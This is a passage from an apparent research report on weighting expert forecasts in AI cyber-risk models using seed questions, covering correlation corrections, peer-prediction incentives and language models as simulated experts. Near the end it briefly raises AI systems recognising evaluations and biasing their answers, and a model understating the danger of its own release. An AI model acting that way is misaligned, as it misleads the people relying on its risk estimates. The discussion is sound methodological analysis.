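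Insurance claims avoid some of this, since a company has to report an attack to get its money back. The insurer also knows how many companies it covers, so it can calculate a rate. Its customers may be better protected than other companies, though, and they may not bother to claim for small losses.

Sources can disagree even when all of them are accurate. If there are 500 attacks in one year and 40% of the victims pay an average ransom of $200,000, payments total $40 million. If there are 600 attacks the next year but only 25% of the victims pay, at the same average, payments fall to $30 million even though attacks have risen by 20%. A question about "ransomware growth" would then have opposite answers depending on whether it counted attacks or payments. Neither figure measures the damage per attack, which also includes lost business and repair costs.

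Jackson and colleagues point out that disagreement between sources also makes it difficult to backtest a risk model, meaning to compare its predictions with past values. A seed question avoids part of this problem by specifying one report and one measure in advance. But if one report puts losses at $1 billion and another at $3 billion, the modeller's choice of report determines which experts look accurate. The damage parameter should reflect the true losses, and nobody knows which report is closer to them.

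Even an accurate total mixes the effect of AI with everything else that changed that year. One partial remedy would be to ask experts about the difference in growth between two kinds of attack. Suppose attacks that begin with a deceptive message grow by 40%, and equipment attacks that AI cannot help much with grow by 10%. The 30-percentage-point gap excludes influences that affect both kinds equally, such as a general rise in crime, but still includes anything besides AI that affects only one, such as better email filters.

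Counts of incidents in which criminals used AI agents are probably the weakest seed questions among the yearly data, although their subject is the most relevant. Incident databases such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker collect reports of AI-related harm, but the count depends on what people choose to disclose. A higher count next year might mean more attacks, better detection or a developer disclosing more. The numbers may also be very small, which makes it awkward for experts to give quantiles.

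A question about a yearly figure can resolve in less than a year. If the modeller asks in November about the current year, the answer may arrive in early spring. Several figures from the same year provide less information than the same number of independent figures, because a single police operation against a large crew could reduce attacks, payments and claims together.

### What each source can provide

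The numbers of questions and the waiting times below are rough estimates for one elicitation.

| Source | Usable questions | Wait for the answer | Cost | Parameter it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with people | 1 to 12 per trial, often closely related | 6 to 12 months from the start of the trial | $1.9 million for the biology trial, but only a few thousand dollars to collect forecasts | Success probability with and without AI, sometimes working speed |
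| Simulated networks | A few for each new AI system | Weeks after the system's release | Under $20 for running simple challenges, far more for building a range with active defenders | Success probability of single steps and whole attacks when AI does the work |
| Yearly attack and loss data | About 5 to 10, affected by the same events | 3 to 15 months | Low if someone already publishes the figures | Number of attacks and damage per attack, but not AI's share of the change |

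The following questions show what a modeller could ask for each source. The organisations and numbers are invented.

The first concerns a trial, and asks for uplift directly so that an expert cannot do well only by knowing how beginners perform without AI:

> A research institute will ask 160 people with basic computer training to complete an attack on a practice network within six hours. It will randomly select 80 of them to have access to an AI agent. By how many percentage points will the completion rate in the group with AI exceed the rate in the other group? Please give your 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Negative numbers are allowed.

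> *Resolution:* The institute publishes both rates by 30 June 2027. It includes everyone assigned to a group and counts anyone who leaves early as a failure. If more than 16 people leave either group, the modeller drops the question.

If about 30% of people in each group would succeed, then in nine trials out of ten chance alone would produce a difference between the groups of up to 12 percentage points in either direction. The experts should know this before they answer.

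A question about a simulated network can give the experts the AI system's ability and ask what a defence would change. This is close to SaferAI's target questions, which also tell the expert what the AI system can do:

> An AI agent completed an attack on a simulated company network in 24 of 40 attempts, with nobody defending the network. The institute will repeat the test with two experienced security staff on duty, who can see the usual alerts and disconnect any computer. In what percentage of 40 new attempts will the same agent complete the attack? Please give your 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

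> *Resolution:* The agent gets the same instructions, time and computing budget as before. Six pairs of security staff take turns, and none of them has seen the earlier attempts. The institute reports the result by 31 March 2027. If technical faults stop more than four attempts, the modeller drops the question.

For the yearly data, an insurer's records provide a known number of companies and a single definition of an attack:

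> An insurer covers 20,000 companies with 10 to 250 employees. In 2025, 9 out of every 1,000 made a claim for a ransomware attack. How many out of every 1,000 will make a claim for a ransomware attack that began in 2026? Please give your 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles by 30 November 2026.

> *Resolution:* The insurer counts each company once and includes all claims it receives by 28 February 2027, paid or not. It applied the same deadline to the 2025 figure. It reports the rate by 31 March. If it changes which attacks its policies cover during 2026, the modeller drops the question.

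A good answer to the last question would support an expert's estimates of how often crews successfully attack such companies. It would not show whether the expert can estimate the number of attempts and the probability of success separately, because failed attacks rarely lead to a claim.

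## Whether the available questions are enough to weight experts

Benchmarks, trials, cyber ranges and loss data could all supply seed questions for an AI risk model. To weight experts by their answers, a modeller needs enough of these questions, and the experts' errors on them must be reasonably independent. The questions must also test the judgement the target questions require, and resolve while the risk model is still current.

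### What three questions can show

Suppose a modeller finds only three good seed questions. One true answer falls below an expert's 5% quantile, one between that and the median, one between the median and the 95% quantile, and none above. Missing one answer in three is a poor record for someone who gives 90% ranges, but counts of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give a statistical accuracy of 0.46, far above the 0.05 threshold. With the same record over twelve questions, the counts are 4, 4, 4 and 0 and the score is about 0.016. The score falls because the formula multiplies the distance between the observed and expected shares, which is the same in both cases, by twice the number of questions.

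Both scores use the chi-squared approximation, which is poor for small sets of questions. It is close for counts of 1, 1, 1 and 0, where the exact probability is 0.45. But the best possible record on three questions, in which every answer falls inside the expert's range, with two on one side of the medians and one on the other, scores 0.81 when the exact probability is 1. Three questions also allow only eight different scores, too few for a modeller to make fine distinctions between experts.

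A small set of questions also often fails to catch overconfidence. The malware analyst's 90% ranges contained four of ten true answers. Three of the others fell below his ranges and three above. If later answers fall in the same proportions, his score will drop below 0.05 about 43% of the time with three questions and about 90% of the time with ten.

A modeller could probably collect ten AI seed questions, and perhaps twenty. But the ransomware model needs estimates of four kinds of quantity, namely the number of crews, the attempts per crew, the success probability and the damage per attack. When an elicitation covers several disciplines, Hanea and Nane advise a balanced selection of seed questions, or a separate panel for each discipline if there is money for it. Ten questions for each kind would make 40, nearly as many as the 50 estimates the experts already give in each round. Benchmarks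 and cyber ranges might supply ten questions on success probabilities. Yearly data offer perhaps five to ten questions for the other three kinds combined, and most of these are closely related.

### Twelve questions that miss together

If AI improves faster than everyone expected between the elicitation and the day the answers are known, most benchmark scores will be higher than predicted. An expert who underestimated one will probably have underestimated the others. Twelve such questions provide much less evidence than twelve independent ones would, but the classical model scores experts as if the questions were independent.

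Yuri Calleo's October 2026 paper, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, works out how much less. It defines an effective number of questions, which is the number of independent questions that would carry the same information:

effective number = N / design effect

The design effect is 1 when the questions are independent and grows as they become more closely related. If every pair of questions has the same correlation ρ, Calleo's general formula reduces to

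design effect = 1 + (N − 1) × (0.271ρ + 0.214ρ² + 0.150ρ³ + …)

Here ρ measures how strongly a high answer on one question, relative to the expert's range, goes with a high answer on another. The coefficients of its powers apply to the 5%, 50% and 95% format. They add up to 1, so the bracketed sum is smaller than ρ. Sorting the answers into four intervals discards some information about their correlation.

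Nobody has measured ρ for AI benchmark questions, so assume it is 0.5. The bracket then comes to about 0.21, and twelve questions have a design effect of 1 + 11 × 0.21, or 3.3. Their effective number is 3.6. Adding questions of the same kind hardly helps:

| Correlation between questions | Effective number of 12 | Effective number of 30 | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 30 | none |
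| 0.25 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

Suppose an expert's counts on the twelve benchmark results are 0, 4, 4 and 4, so that none falls below her 5% quantile and four fall above her 95% quantile. If the results are scored as independent questions, her score is 0.016, the same as for the reversed counts above, and she would lose most of her weight. With 3.6 effective questions, her score rises to about 0.37, which would be no reason to doubt her.

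The difference arises because an expert whose ranges are right can still have such a bad year by chance. If the answers are independent, four or more of twelve will exceed her 95% quantile about one time in 450. If the answers have a correlation of 0.5, this happens about one time in 21.

Using more questions makes this problem worse if the modeller ignores the correlation. Calleo simulated experts whose ranges were exactly right, so about 5% of them should have scored below 0.05. When the questions were strongly correlated, 14% scored below 0.05 with 10 questions, 39% with 30 and 68% with 100.

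The unfairness is greatest for honest experts who know little about what drives the answers. In another simulation, 25.5% of well-calibrated generalists scored below 0.05, compared with about 9% after a correction for dependence. Better-informed experts are affected less because their estimates already account for part of what moves the answers together. The incident responder would be like these generalists on benchmark questions. Even if her wide ranges correctly describe her uncertainty about AI, as they may, she could still lose most of her weighting after a year of unexpectedly fast progress.

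### Correcting for the correlation

The simplest correction uses an existing setting in the Excalibur software, calibration power, which scales the number of questions used in the score. Calleo shows that dividing the number of questions by the design effect is the same as setting this power to one over the design effect, or 30% in the example. Hanea and Nane advise using the setting only to compare studies with different numbers of questions. They add that when all experts score very badly, experience suggests using equal weights rather than weights found by adjusting the power. Their caution makes sense here, because a modeller who can choose the correlation can also choose how lenient the scoring is.

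Estimating the correlation from the answers would be better, but a dozen answers provide little evidence. Calleo tried this on three published studies whose seed questions asked for the same kinds of quantity in different regions and years. In one, on political violence, eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. The main estimate was that the 21 questions provided as much information as about 11 independent ones. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 8 to 15.

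If all twelve answers are higher than an expert expected, she may habitually underestimate AI, or the year may have been unusual. Calleo points out that one set of answers cannot fully separate these explanations, so no correction can either. Answers from earlier years would help, but only if the same experts had made forecasts then, or if the modeller had some other record of how such quantities move together.

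A modeller can do more about the correlation when choosing the questions. Suppose the twelve questions come from four sources, three from each, with a correlation of 0.5 within a source and none between sources. The design effect falls to 1.4 and the effective number of questions rises to 8.4, more than twice as many as for twelve benchmark questions. Hanea and Nane also want seed questions to be as diverse as possible, because they then separate experts better. The figure of 8.4 is optimistic, since real sources would not be fully unrelated. A leap in AI ability would affect benchmarks, cyber ranges and perhaps attack counts.

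Correlated questions also weaken part of the evidence for performance weighting. If one event affected all the answers in a study, an expert who happened to expect it will score well in cross-validation, both on the questions used to set the weights and on those held back. Calleo recommends keeping related questions on the same side of the split.

### Does accuracy carry over to attackers?

The available questions may be relevant for two reasons. First, people who give narrow ranges on one subject probably do so on a neighbouring one. Second, questions about trials and cyber ranges with defenders require an expert to judge how well technical skill holds up with unfamiliar users and against alert security staff, and a target question about an attack step requires much the same judgement. SaferAI's two malware panels disagreed about how well skill holds up in those conditions.

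The forecasters who predicted the laboratory trial's outcome treated it as evidence about real danger. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold difference in laboratory success about doubled the estimated risk. Most forecasters also thought that success at the trial's tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to make an influenza virus. They saw a weaker link to outbreaks, which also depend on what people decide to do with that ability.

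The evidence that skill at predicting the trial's result matters is less encouraging than the evidence that the result itself matters. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that experts who do well on one type of task will do well on another. They mention two studies in which experts who gave better quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities. Estimating uplift means judging how a success probability changes with an AI system's ability, so it is partly a judgement about dependence. Good quantiles for next year's benchmark scores might therefore be little evidence that an expert can estimate uplift well.

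According to METR, AI systems were already outperforming biology experts on benchmarks when the biology trial began. Someone could therefore have forecast the benchmarks perfectly and still been wrong about the trial. Real attacks are even less like benchmarks than the trial was, and real attackers, unlike trial participants, choose their own tasks.

Attackers also change their methods. Murray, Quarks and colleagues give the example of the ransomware group Clop, which was well known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it. A group that no longer encrypts data doesn't need some of the skills that a benchmark or cyber range tests. To foresee such a change, an expert needs to know how criminals make money, and an expert's record on questions about AI tests doesn't show whether they know this.

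It is therefore reasonable to carry weights over to technical steps, such as gaining an administrator's rights, when the seed questions come from realistic tests. The case is weak for the number of crews or the damage per attack. This limits the value of the weights a good deal. Reliable weights for success probabilities would leave the other three kinds of estimate as uncertain as before, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues found that all four kinds contribute about equally to the uncertainty in total risk.

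### Borrowing results before publication

Waiting for answers is the easiest of these problems to avoid, at least in principle. Laboratories and testing institutes always have results they have not yet published. Suppose an institute finishes a set of tests in March and plans to publish the results in June. In April it gives them to one member of the modelling team, who turns them into questions and then stays out of the interviews. The experts learn how the institute ran each test and give their quantiles in a live session, and the modeller can compute the weights that evening.

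Nobody appears to have weighted the experts behind an AI risk model in this way. Researchers in other fields have long taken seed questions from confidential records, such as reports on *Salmonella* outbreaks. The closest equivalent in AI is the laboratory trial run by the non-profit Active Site. Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, while the trial was still under way, and the forecasters answered before the results were in.

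But the Institute did not turn the forecasters' scores into weights, and its questions were all about one trial, so the answers were related. A modeller who wants a dozen fairly independent questions would have to persuade several institutes to cooperate at once.

The first difficulty is that a question has to describe the test well enough for an expert to answer it, and that description may be sensitive. For example, to ask how often an unreleased AI agent completes an attack when defenders are present, the modeller might have to reveal how often it succeeds without them. A developer may not want nine outsiders to know that rate, and an institute may worry about describing a working method of attack.

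Leaked answers would do more damage here than with public forecasts. An expert who had seen all ten results, each a percentage near 50%, could give ranges one percentage point wide around them, with medians just above half of the answers and just below the rest. His statistical accuracy would be only 0.55, because all ten answers would fall inside his ranges when one in ten should fall outside, but his information score would be about 3.8. If he joined the panel of the responder, the tester and the malware analyst, he would receive about 84% of the total weight. The scores alone could not show whether he knew the subject or had seen the answers.

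Excluding everyone who might have heard the answers would make it harder to fill the panel. SaferAI needed people who knew both AI and cybersecurity, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues describe the pool of such people as small. Many people in that pool presumably work for the organisations that would supply the questions. If an institute supplied questions, its staff, and perhaps their close collaborators, could not serve on the panel.

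The hardest problem to notice is selection. An institute is likely to hold back results that seem dangerous, and those will often be the ones in which AI did surprisingly well. If it runs 20 tests and shares the ten results that worry it least, experts who expect little of AI will look more accurate than they are. A developer might also prefer questions that make worried experts look bad. Selection can work in the other direction if researchers share mainly the striking results they are about to publish. The institute could guard against this by listing all its tests before running them and letting the modeller draw from the list at random. Results too dangerous for the panel to see would still be missing, but the modeller would know how many there were.

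### How long a weight lasts

Weights may not stay valid for long, even when the answers arrive promptly. An expert's score partly reflects habits that may last for years, such as giving ranges that are too narrow. It also reflects knowledge of particular AI systems and criminal groups, which goes out of date. Murray, Quarks and colleagues warn that sources more than a year old may no longer describe the current situation in cybercrime, and that risk models will need constant revision. They also note that ransom payments and recovery costs can fluctuate wildly from year to year.

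A low weight given to an expert for severe overconfidence is probably safer to reuse than a high weight given for knowing the latest AI systems. It is hard to say how much safer, because experts can learn from their results and the classical model's single score for statistical accuracy cannot show which part of an expert's record will last. Scoring a standing panel of experts in two successive years could show how well their weights last. If the rankings changed greatly, a modeller would have to test the experts again for each new version of the risk model.

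Differences between the seed questions and the target questions also matter. An expert tested on AI systems that give advice may have to estimate what happens when an AI agent carries out the attack itself. The weights could then be out of date when the modeller computes them, even if the seed answers arrived within a week.

### What weighting could gain

Despite these problems, the choice of experts can matter a great deal. Suppose an attack has five steps and one expert gives each step a 60% chance of success, given success in the step before. Another gives each step 45%. On a single step they are only 15 percentage points apart. For the whole attack, their estimates are

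0.60⁵ = 0.078 and 0.45⁵ = 0.018

With 2,000 attempts a year and $500,000 of damage per success, one expert's answers imply about $78 million of damage a year, about four times the roughly $18 million implied by the other's.

Equal weighting, with each expert's answers kept together as in the ransomware study, gives a success probability of 0.048 and damage of $48 million. If the expert who said 45% is right, the estimate is 2.6 times too high. If the other is right, it is 38% too low. Moving all the weight to the right expert would remove the error. But if the expert who said 45% is right and a few unrepresentative seed questions shift all the weight to the other, the estimate will be 4.2 times too high, compared with 2.6 times under equal weights.

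Better weights could change the estimate in this example by at most a factor of four, and the typical gain is likely to be much smaller. In the 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues examined, the error of the best guess was only about 13% larger with equal weighting than with performance weighting, even when the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them. Calleo's simulations tested the weights on new questions, with a panel in which half the experts gave bad ranges. In the setting with the most strongly related seed questions, performance weighting without a cutoff reduced the error by 17% compared with equal weighting. When the modeller chose the cutoff by optimisation, as is usual, one or two experts got almost all the weight and the gain fell to 4%.

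Correcting the scores for dependence did not increase the gain, which with the correction was 14% without a cutoff and 2% with an optimised one. The uncorrected scores penalised every expert too heavily, but in these simulations they penalised the least reliable experts most. The correction is still worth making because a modeller needs an accurate score to judge whether an expert's ranges are believable, but it shouldn't be expected to improve the forecast.

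Weighting experts may change a single number in a risk model even less. The 15 panelists who forecast the laboratory trial most accurately gave a median estimate of outbreak risk that was within a factor of two of the whole panel's.

### When everyone is wrong in the same direction

Weighting can only combine the views that the experts hold, so if every expert's median is too high, the median of the combined distribution will be too high whatever the weights. If a value is below every expert's median, each expert gives less than a 50% chance that the truth lies below it. The weighted average of these chances is also below 50%, so the combined median cannot be that low.

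If the true success probability in the five-step attack is 30% per step, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.30⁵, or 0.0024. Equal weighting of the two experts overestimates this by a factor of 20. The best possible weights put everything on the expert who said 45%, and the estimate is still 7.6 times too high. Performance weighting removes more than half of the error, but a modeller who compared only the two experts would not notice the error that remains.

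In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, most participants predicted dates for the virology test that were years too late. Weighting could have helped only to the extent that a few of them had expected an early date, or had at least given it a fair chance. The participants' backgrounds ranged from laboratory biology to general forecasting, but this did not prevent the mistake.

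AI risk models can also contain a shared error before the experts give any estimates. SaferAI told everyone in the malware workshop that the attacking group succeeds 25% of the time without AI. If that figure is wrong, it biases all the answers in the same direction. Murray, Quarks and colleagues worry about this kind of anchoring when a specialist reviews a finished baseline model. They also leave out new defences that companies might introduce in response to AI, because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster. If that assumption is wrong, the model may overstate the risk however well the modeller has weighted the experts.

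Seed questions can reveal an error that all the experts share, even though weighting the experts cannot remove it. In the nuclear study, 13 of 14 measured deposition velocities were above the combined median, so the panel as a whole had plainly guessed too low. The same pattern would be harder to interpret with AI, because twelve benchmark scores above the combined median might reflect a lasting bias or one unusual year. The modeller also could not simply raise all the estimates to compensate. Forecasters have underestimated AI on benchmarks and overestimated it in the programming and laboratory trials, so an adjustment based on benchmark scores could make an estimate of uplift less accurate.

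## What modellers can do without enough seed questions

A modeller who finds only three good seed questions still has to turn nine experts' answers into a damage estimate. The usual fallback is to let the experts discuss their answers and then weight them equally. A modeller can also ask forecasters with a track record on other subjects, pay experts for predicting each other's answers, replace the experts with language models, or report openly how little is known.

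### Equal weights after discussion

Equal weighting works best when the experts' errors cancel. Discussion can make each expert more accurate, but it also makes their errors more alike, so fewer of them cancel. If n experts have the same typical error, and ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors, then

typical error of the average = typical error of one expert × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

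When the errors of nine experts have a correlation of 0.2, the typical error of their average is 54% of a single expert's. If discussion raises the correlation to 0.5, that figure rises to 75%. Discussion then improves the average only if it cuts each expert's typical error by more than 28%.

There is little direct evidence on whether discussion between experts improves their estimates for questions like those in AI risk models. Murray, Quarks and colleagues suggest that extra rounds improve the estimates in most human Delphi studies, but they give no figure. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) compares a Delphi panel's combined distribution with the true answers to 11 calibration questions. Such a check can show whether the final distribution is reliable, but to find out what discussion added, a modeller also has to score the answers given before it. SaferAI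 collected answers before and after discussion in both its studies, but the questions had no known answers. Lorenz and Fritz report that the spread of the human answers in the ransomware study fell by about a quarter between rounds, which doesn't show whether the experts moved towards the truth.

Even three seed questions would help here. If nine experts answer them before and after the discussion, the modeller gets 27 pairs of answers. These could show whether discussion tends to bring answers closer to the truth, though they are too few to weight individual experts. The result would be fragile, because one useful hint about one question could improve a third of the pairs.

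### Forecasters with a record on other subjects

Some people have already answered hundreds of questions whose outcomes are now known. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock, won the first two years of a forecasting tournament with questions about armed conflicts, commodity prices and the fall of governments. *Research summary prediction polling* reports that the project's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts across 200 questions. This measure is lenient because it counts 51% and 99% the same. If 80% of the questions ended in "no", someone who always answered "no" would score 80%. Beating other teams on the same questions is better evidence of skill.

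It is unclear how far that skill extends. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought good generalist forecasters could compete with specialists on some tasks, but doubted that this would hold for highly technical questions, such as how much a given AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. ForecastBench, a project that compares the forecasts of people and AI systems, has not yet covered such questions.

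The laboratory trial in biology is consistent with this doubt. Superforecasters were best at predicting how rarely novices succeed, but the trial was too small to show who best judged the effect of AI. A modeller could therefore ask forecasters for baseline frequencies, such as the number of ransomware crews, and ask specialists about the steps of an attack. This division relies on a guess about where the forecasters' skill carries over, and results from a few seed questions of each kind would be a better basis for it.

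### Paying experts to predict each other

Experts who know that nobody will ever check their answers have less reason to work hard on them. When the question is about a catastrophe, a reward that arrives afterwards is also a weak incentive. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can verify. Most of them compare each person's answer with other people's.

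The simplest method pays people when their answers match. Lehmann's example is a picture of an Iberian lynx. Someone who recognises the species but expects others to write "lynx" has a better chance of being paid if they write "lynx" too. The payment therefore discourages people from sharing the knowledge that makes them experts.

Reciprocal scoring tries to reduce this problem by using groups. The organiser divides the experts into two panels and pays each panel more the closer its median answer is to the other's. A median is less affected by individual oddities and is often closer to the truth than one person's answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might produce accurate forecasts because, if everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, the natural way to match them is to aim for it too.

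Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested a version of this on questions with known answers. They recruited 1,284 people online for ten forecasting tasks and randomly assigned them to different incentives. One group earned more for predicting the outcomes, and another for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group with neither incentive.

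But as Lehmann points out, these people were predicting the answers of a separate team of superforecasters, not another panel like their own. They may have treated the superforecasters' answer as a good substitute for the truth. AI risk modellers have no panel with a proven record on uplift that could serve the same purpose. In a second study, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. That question is closer to uplift, but nobody can observe what would have happened under each policy, so the study doesn't test accuracy in the same way.

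The method can reward a shared error. Suppose the incident responder correctly believes that one kind of break-in succeeds 30% of the time, but expects the other panel to say 60% because its members have all read the same misleading vendor's report. If the penalty is the squared distance from the other panel's median, she expects to lose 900 points by answering honestly and none by answering 60%. Scoring whole panels reduces her influence on the result, but she still has an incentive to answer 60%.

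Reciprocal scoring can also lead experts to converge on a figure in the instructions. If SaferAI's malware workshop had used it, for example, participants might have stayed close to the 25% baseline they had all seen. For the hardest exercise, where the two panels' estimates were 34 percentage points apart, it would have penalised both panels equally without showing which was closer to the truth.

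Peer-prediction methods use other comparisons. In the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, people give their own answer and also predict how many others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose ten experts judge whether a certain AI system would double a crew's success probability. They typically predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Each "yes" then earns ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and each "no" earns ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. (A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.) People who hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than others do, so they should expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. This scoring can bring out knowledge that only a minority has. But if the four who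 said yes had all read the same mistaken report, they would still earn 0.47 each, because the formula doesn't use the true answer.

Lehmann calls the evidence for these methods "sparse and weak" and does not yet recommend using them in policy, mainly because people struggle to understand how their answers affect their pay. In one of the better results, which is relevant to rare disasters, Atanasov and colleagues found that scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved their estimates of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did.

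*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. That role seems right because reciprocal scoring may get experts to think harder, but weighting experts by their reciprocal scores would favour those who are best at predicting the consensus.

A modeller who can check even one answer can use a simpler incentive. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if there is only a chance that somebody will check. The modeller could tell the experts that a random draw will pick one of ten attack steps for a trial, and that their pay depends on their estimate for that step, which gives them a reason to answer all ten honestly. One result would be far too little to compute weights from, but the modeller could at least compare the estimates for that step with a real outcome rather than with another panel's estimates.

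### Language models as simulated experts

Human experts are scarce and slow, but a modeller can question a language model as often as necessary. Lorenz and Fritz set up panels of five simulated experts by giving the same language model five different roles, such as malware engineer and threat analyst. Another instance of the model summarised the answers anonymously, and the panel then revised its answers. Repeating the ransomware study took about 11 minutes. It cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

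They tested the panels by removing one result at a time from a table of published benchmark scores. The simulated experts estimated the missing score from the remaining scores and descriptions of the AI agents and the benchmark. Across three benchmarks (Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym), the two models' estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other scores would have given errors of 12 to 20 points.

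Memory does not seem to explain this, because the errors on Cybench were about three to four times as large when Lorenz and Fritz asked for the scores without showing the other results. But the panels relied heavily on the agents' names and descriptions. Without them, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym were negative. The test therefore mostly measures how well a language model can rank a familiar AI system among its competitors. On BountyBench, the correlation is also high partly because fixing flaws is much easier for AI than finding them. Within a single type of task, the average correlation was 0.71.

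The uncertainty ranges were much worse than the best guesses, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The low end is about as bad as the malware analyst's four in ten. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as confidence intervals, but a risk model needs usable ranges as well as best guesses.

Lorenz and Fritz treat passing the benchmark test as necessary for an estimator to be reliable, but an estimator that passes could still be wrong about attackers. For the same reason, benchmark forecasts are of limited use as seed questions for human experts.

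### Agreement with human experts

Lorenz and Fritz also compared the simulated panels with human ones. Fritz co-authored the SaferAI ransomware study, so the comparison is not fully independent. For the malware question, GPT-5.1 differed from the more worried human panel by 5.0 percentage points on average. The two human panels were 16.6 points apart, so the model must have differed from the other panel by at least 11.6, and whether this counts as agreement with human experts depends on which panel was right.

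The ransomware results were similar for probabilities but not for counts. These are the median answers for an AI system that can solve the hardest task:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of crews | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per crew per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Product | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because a product of medians is not the median of the products. Still, Opus 4.1's estimates imply about 19 times as many attacks as GPT-5.1's. Both models listed much the same obstacles for criminals, such as police action and a limited number of victims, so a reader could not have told from their reasons which number to trust.

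Murray, Quarks and colleagues also compared estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with those of human experts. The model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, its estimates implied less than a tenth of the increase in total risk that the human estimates did. The researchers suggest that simulated experts may systematically underestimate the risk. But Opus 4.1 estimated far more crews than the humans did, so a modeller can't correct the bias by scaling up every simulated estimate.

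Some of the estimates were low because the ranges were narrow. If a simulated expert keeps its best guess at 10 crews but gives a range of 6 to 16 instead of 1 to 40, the mean of the PERT distribution falls from 13.5 to 10.3, and the expected damage drops by 23%. Murray, Quarks and colleagues found this effect in several scenarios, and it contributed to the odd result that AI seemed to lower the risk from the most capable spies.

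Five simulated experts are also much less diverse than five people. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that first answers differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After discussion, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between models barely changed. A modeller who wants a second opinion is therefore better off adding another model than another persona.

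In the ransomware study, discussion of an ambiguous question removed the only correct reading from one panel. According to the instructions, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was meant to be about the payment when a victim pays, but four of the five simulated experts on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The Opus 4.1 expert that read the question correctly initially answered $575,000, then cut its answer to $275,000 after the summary showed that the others were much lower. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning.

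### Testing language models with seed questions

A language model can answer hundreds of seed questions without getting tired, so performance weighting is easier to try on models than on people. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, did so with multiple-choice exam questions. They used 20% of the questions in each subject to set the weights and the rest to test them. Their formula is simpler than the classical model's:

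weight ∝ the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the correct answers

A model that typically assigns 80% probability to the correct answer therefore gets twice the weight of one that assigns it 40%. If three good models typically assign it 90%, 85% and 80%, their weights are nearly equal, at 35%, 33% and 31%. The results fit this. With three similar models, the weights made almost no difference on the easier questions (94.0% correct, against 93.9% for equal weighting) and raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.0% on the harder ones. With seven models of mixed quality, they raised accuracy from 92.1% to 94.3% on the easier questions and from 83.8% to 87.8% on the harder ones, but the best single model still did slightly better on the harder questions, at 88.0%.

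Zheng and Zhang tested no questions about risk. Their method removes the limit on how many questions an expert has time to answer, but a modeller still needs questions that resemble the targets. For language models, the answers must also be missing from their training data, which rules out most published records.

Another objection to simulated experts is what Jackson and colleagues call epistemic circularity, meaning that the tool estimating the risk is the same kind of system as the one under assessment. If language models share a blind spot about what language models can do, it will affect both the danger and the estimate of it. As AI systems get better at recognising evaluations, their answers could also become biased in ways that serve a goal other than accuracy.

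Seed questions offer only limited protection against this. A system could predict benchmark scores accurately and still give low estimates of the danger from its own release, which nobody can check. Using another developer's model helps with a bias towards one company's products, but not with errors that models have learned from the same training data. Jackson and colleagues don't think that circularity rules out simulated experts, because human experts are scarce. They want people to oversee the estimates and test them against outside data, and they note that policymakers may trust a human panel more even where a language model is equally accurate.

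### Showing the disagreement

A modeller can also report a separate result for each expert instead of averaging their answers. Suppose again that eight experts' answers imply ransomware damage of $100 million a year and the ninth's imply $2 billion, which averages $311 million. A new defence would prevent a quarter of the damage and cost $60 million a year. Using the average, it would prevent $78 million of damage a year and be worth buying. Using the answers of any of the eight experts, it would prevent only $25 million and not be worth its cost. If it cost $20 million instead, it would be worth buying whichever expert was right. The average favours buying at either price, so a reader who saw only the average couldn't tell that the case for buying at $60 million depends on one expert.

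Modellers can decide in advance when to publish a single number and when to publish a range. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), which uses language models and people to rate political positions from −10 to +10, sets such a rule. It publishes the panel's median, but shows a range if the raters' typical distance from that median is at least 3 points. Each language model counts once, however many rounds it answers. A similar rule would stop a risk modeller from choosing how to present the results after seeing them.

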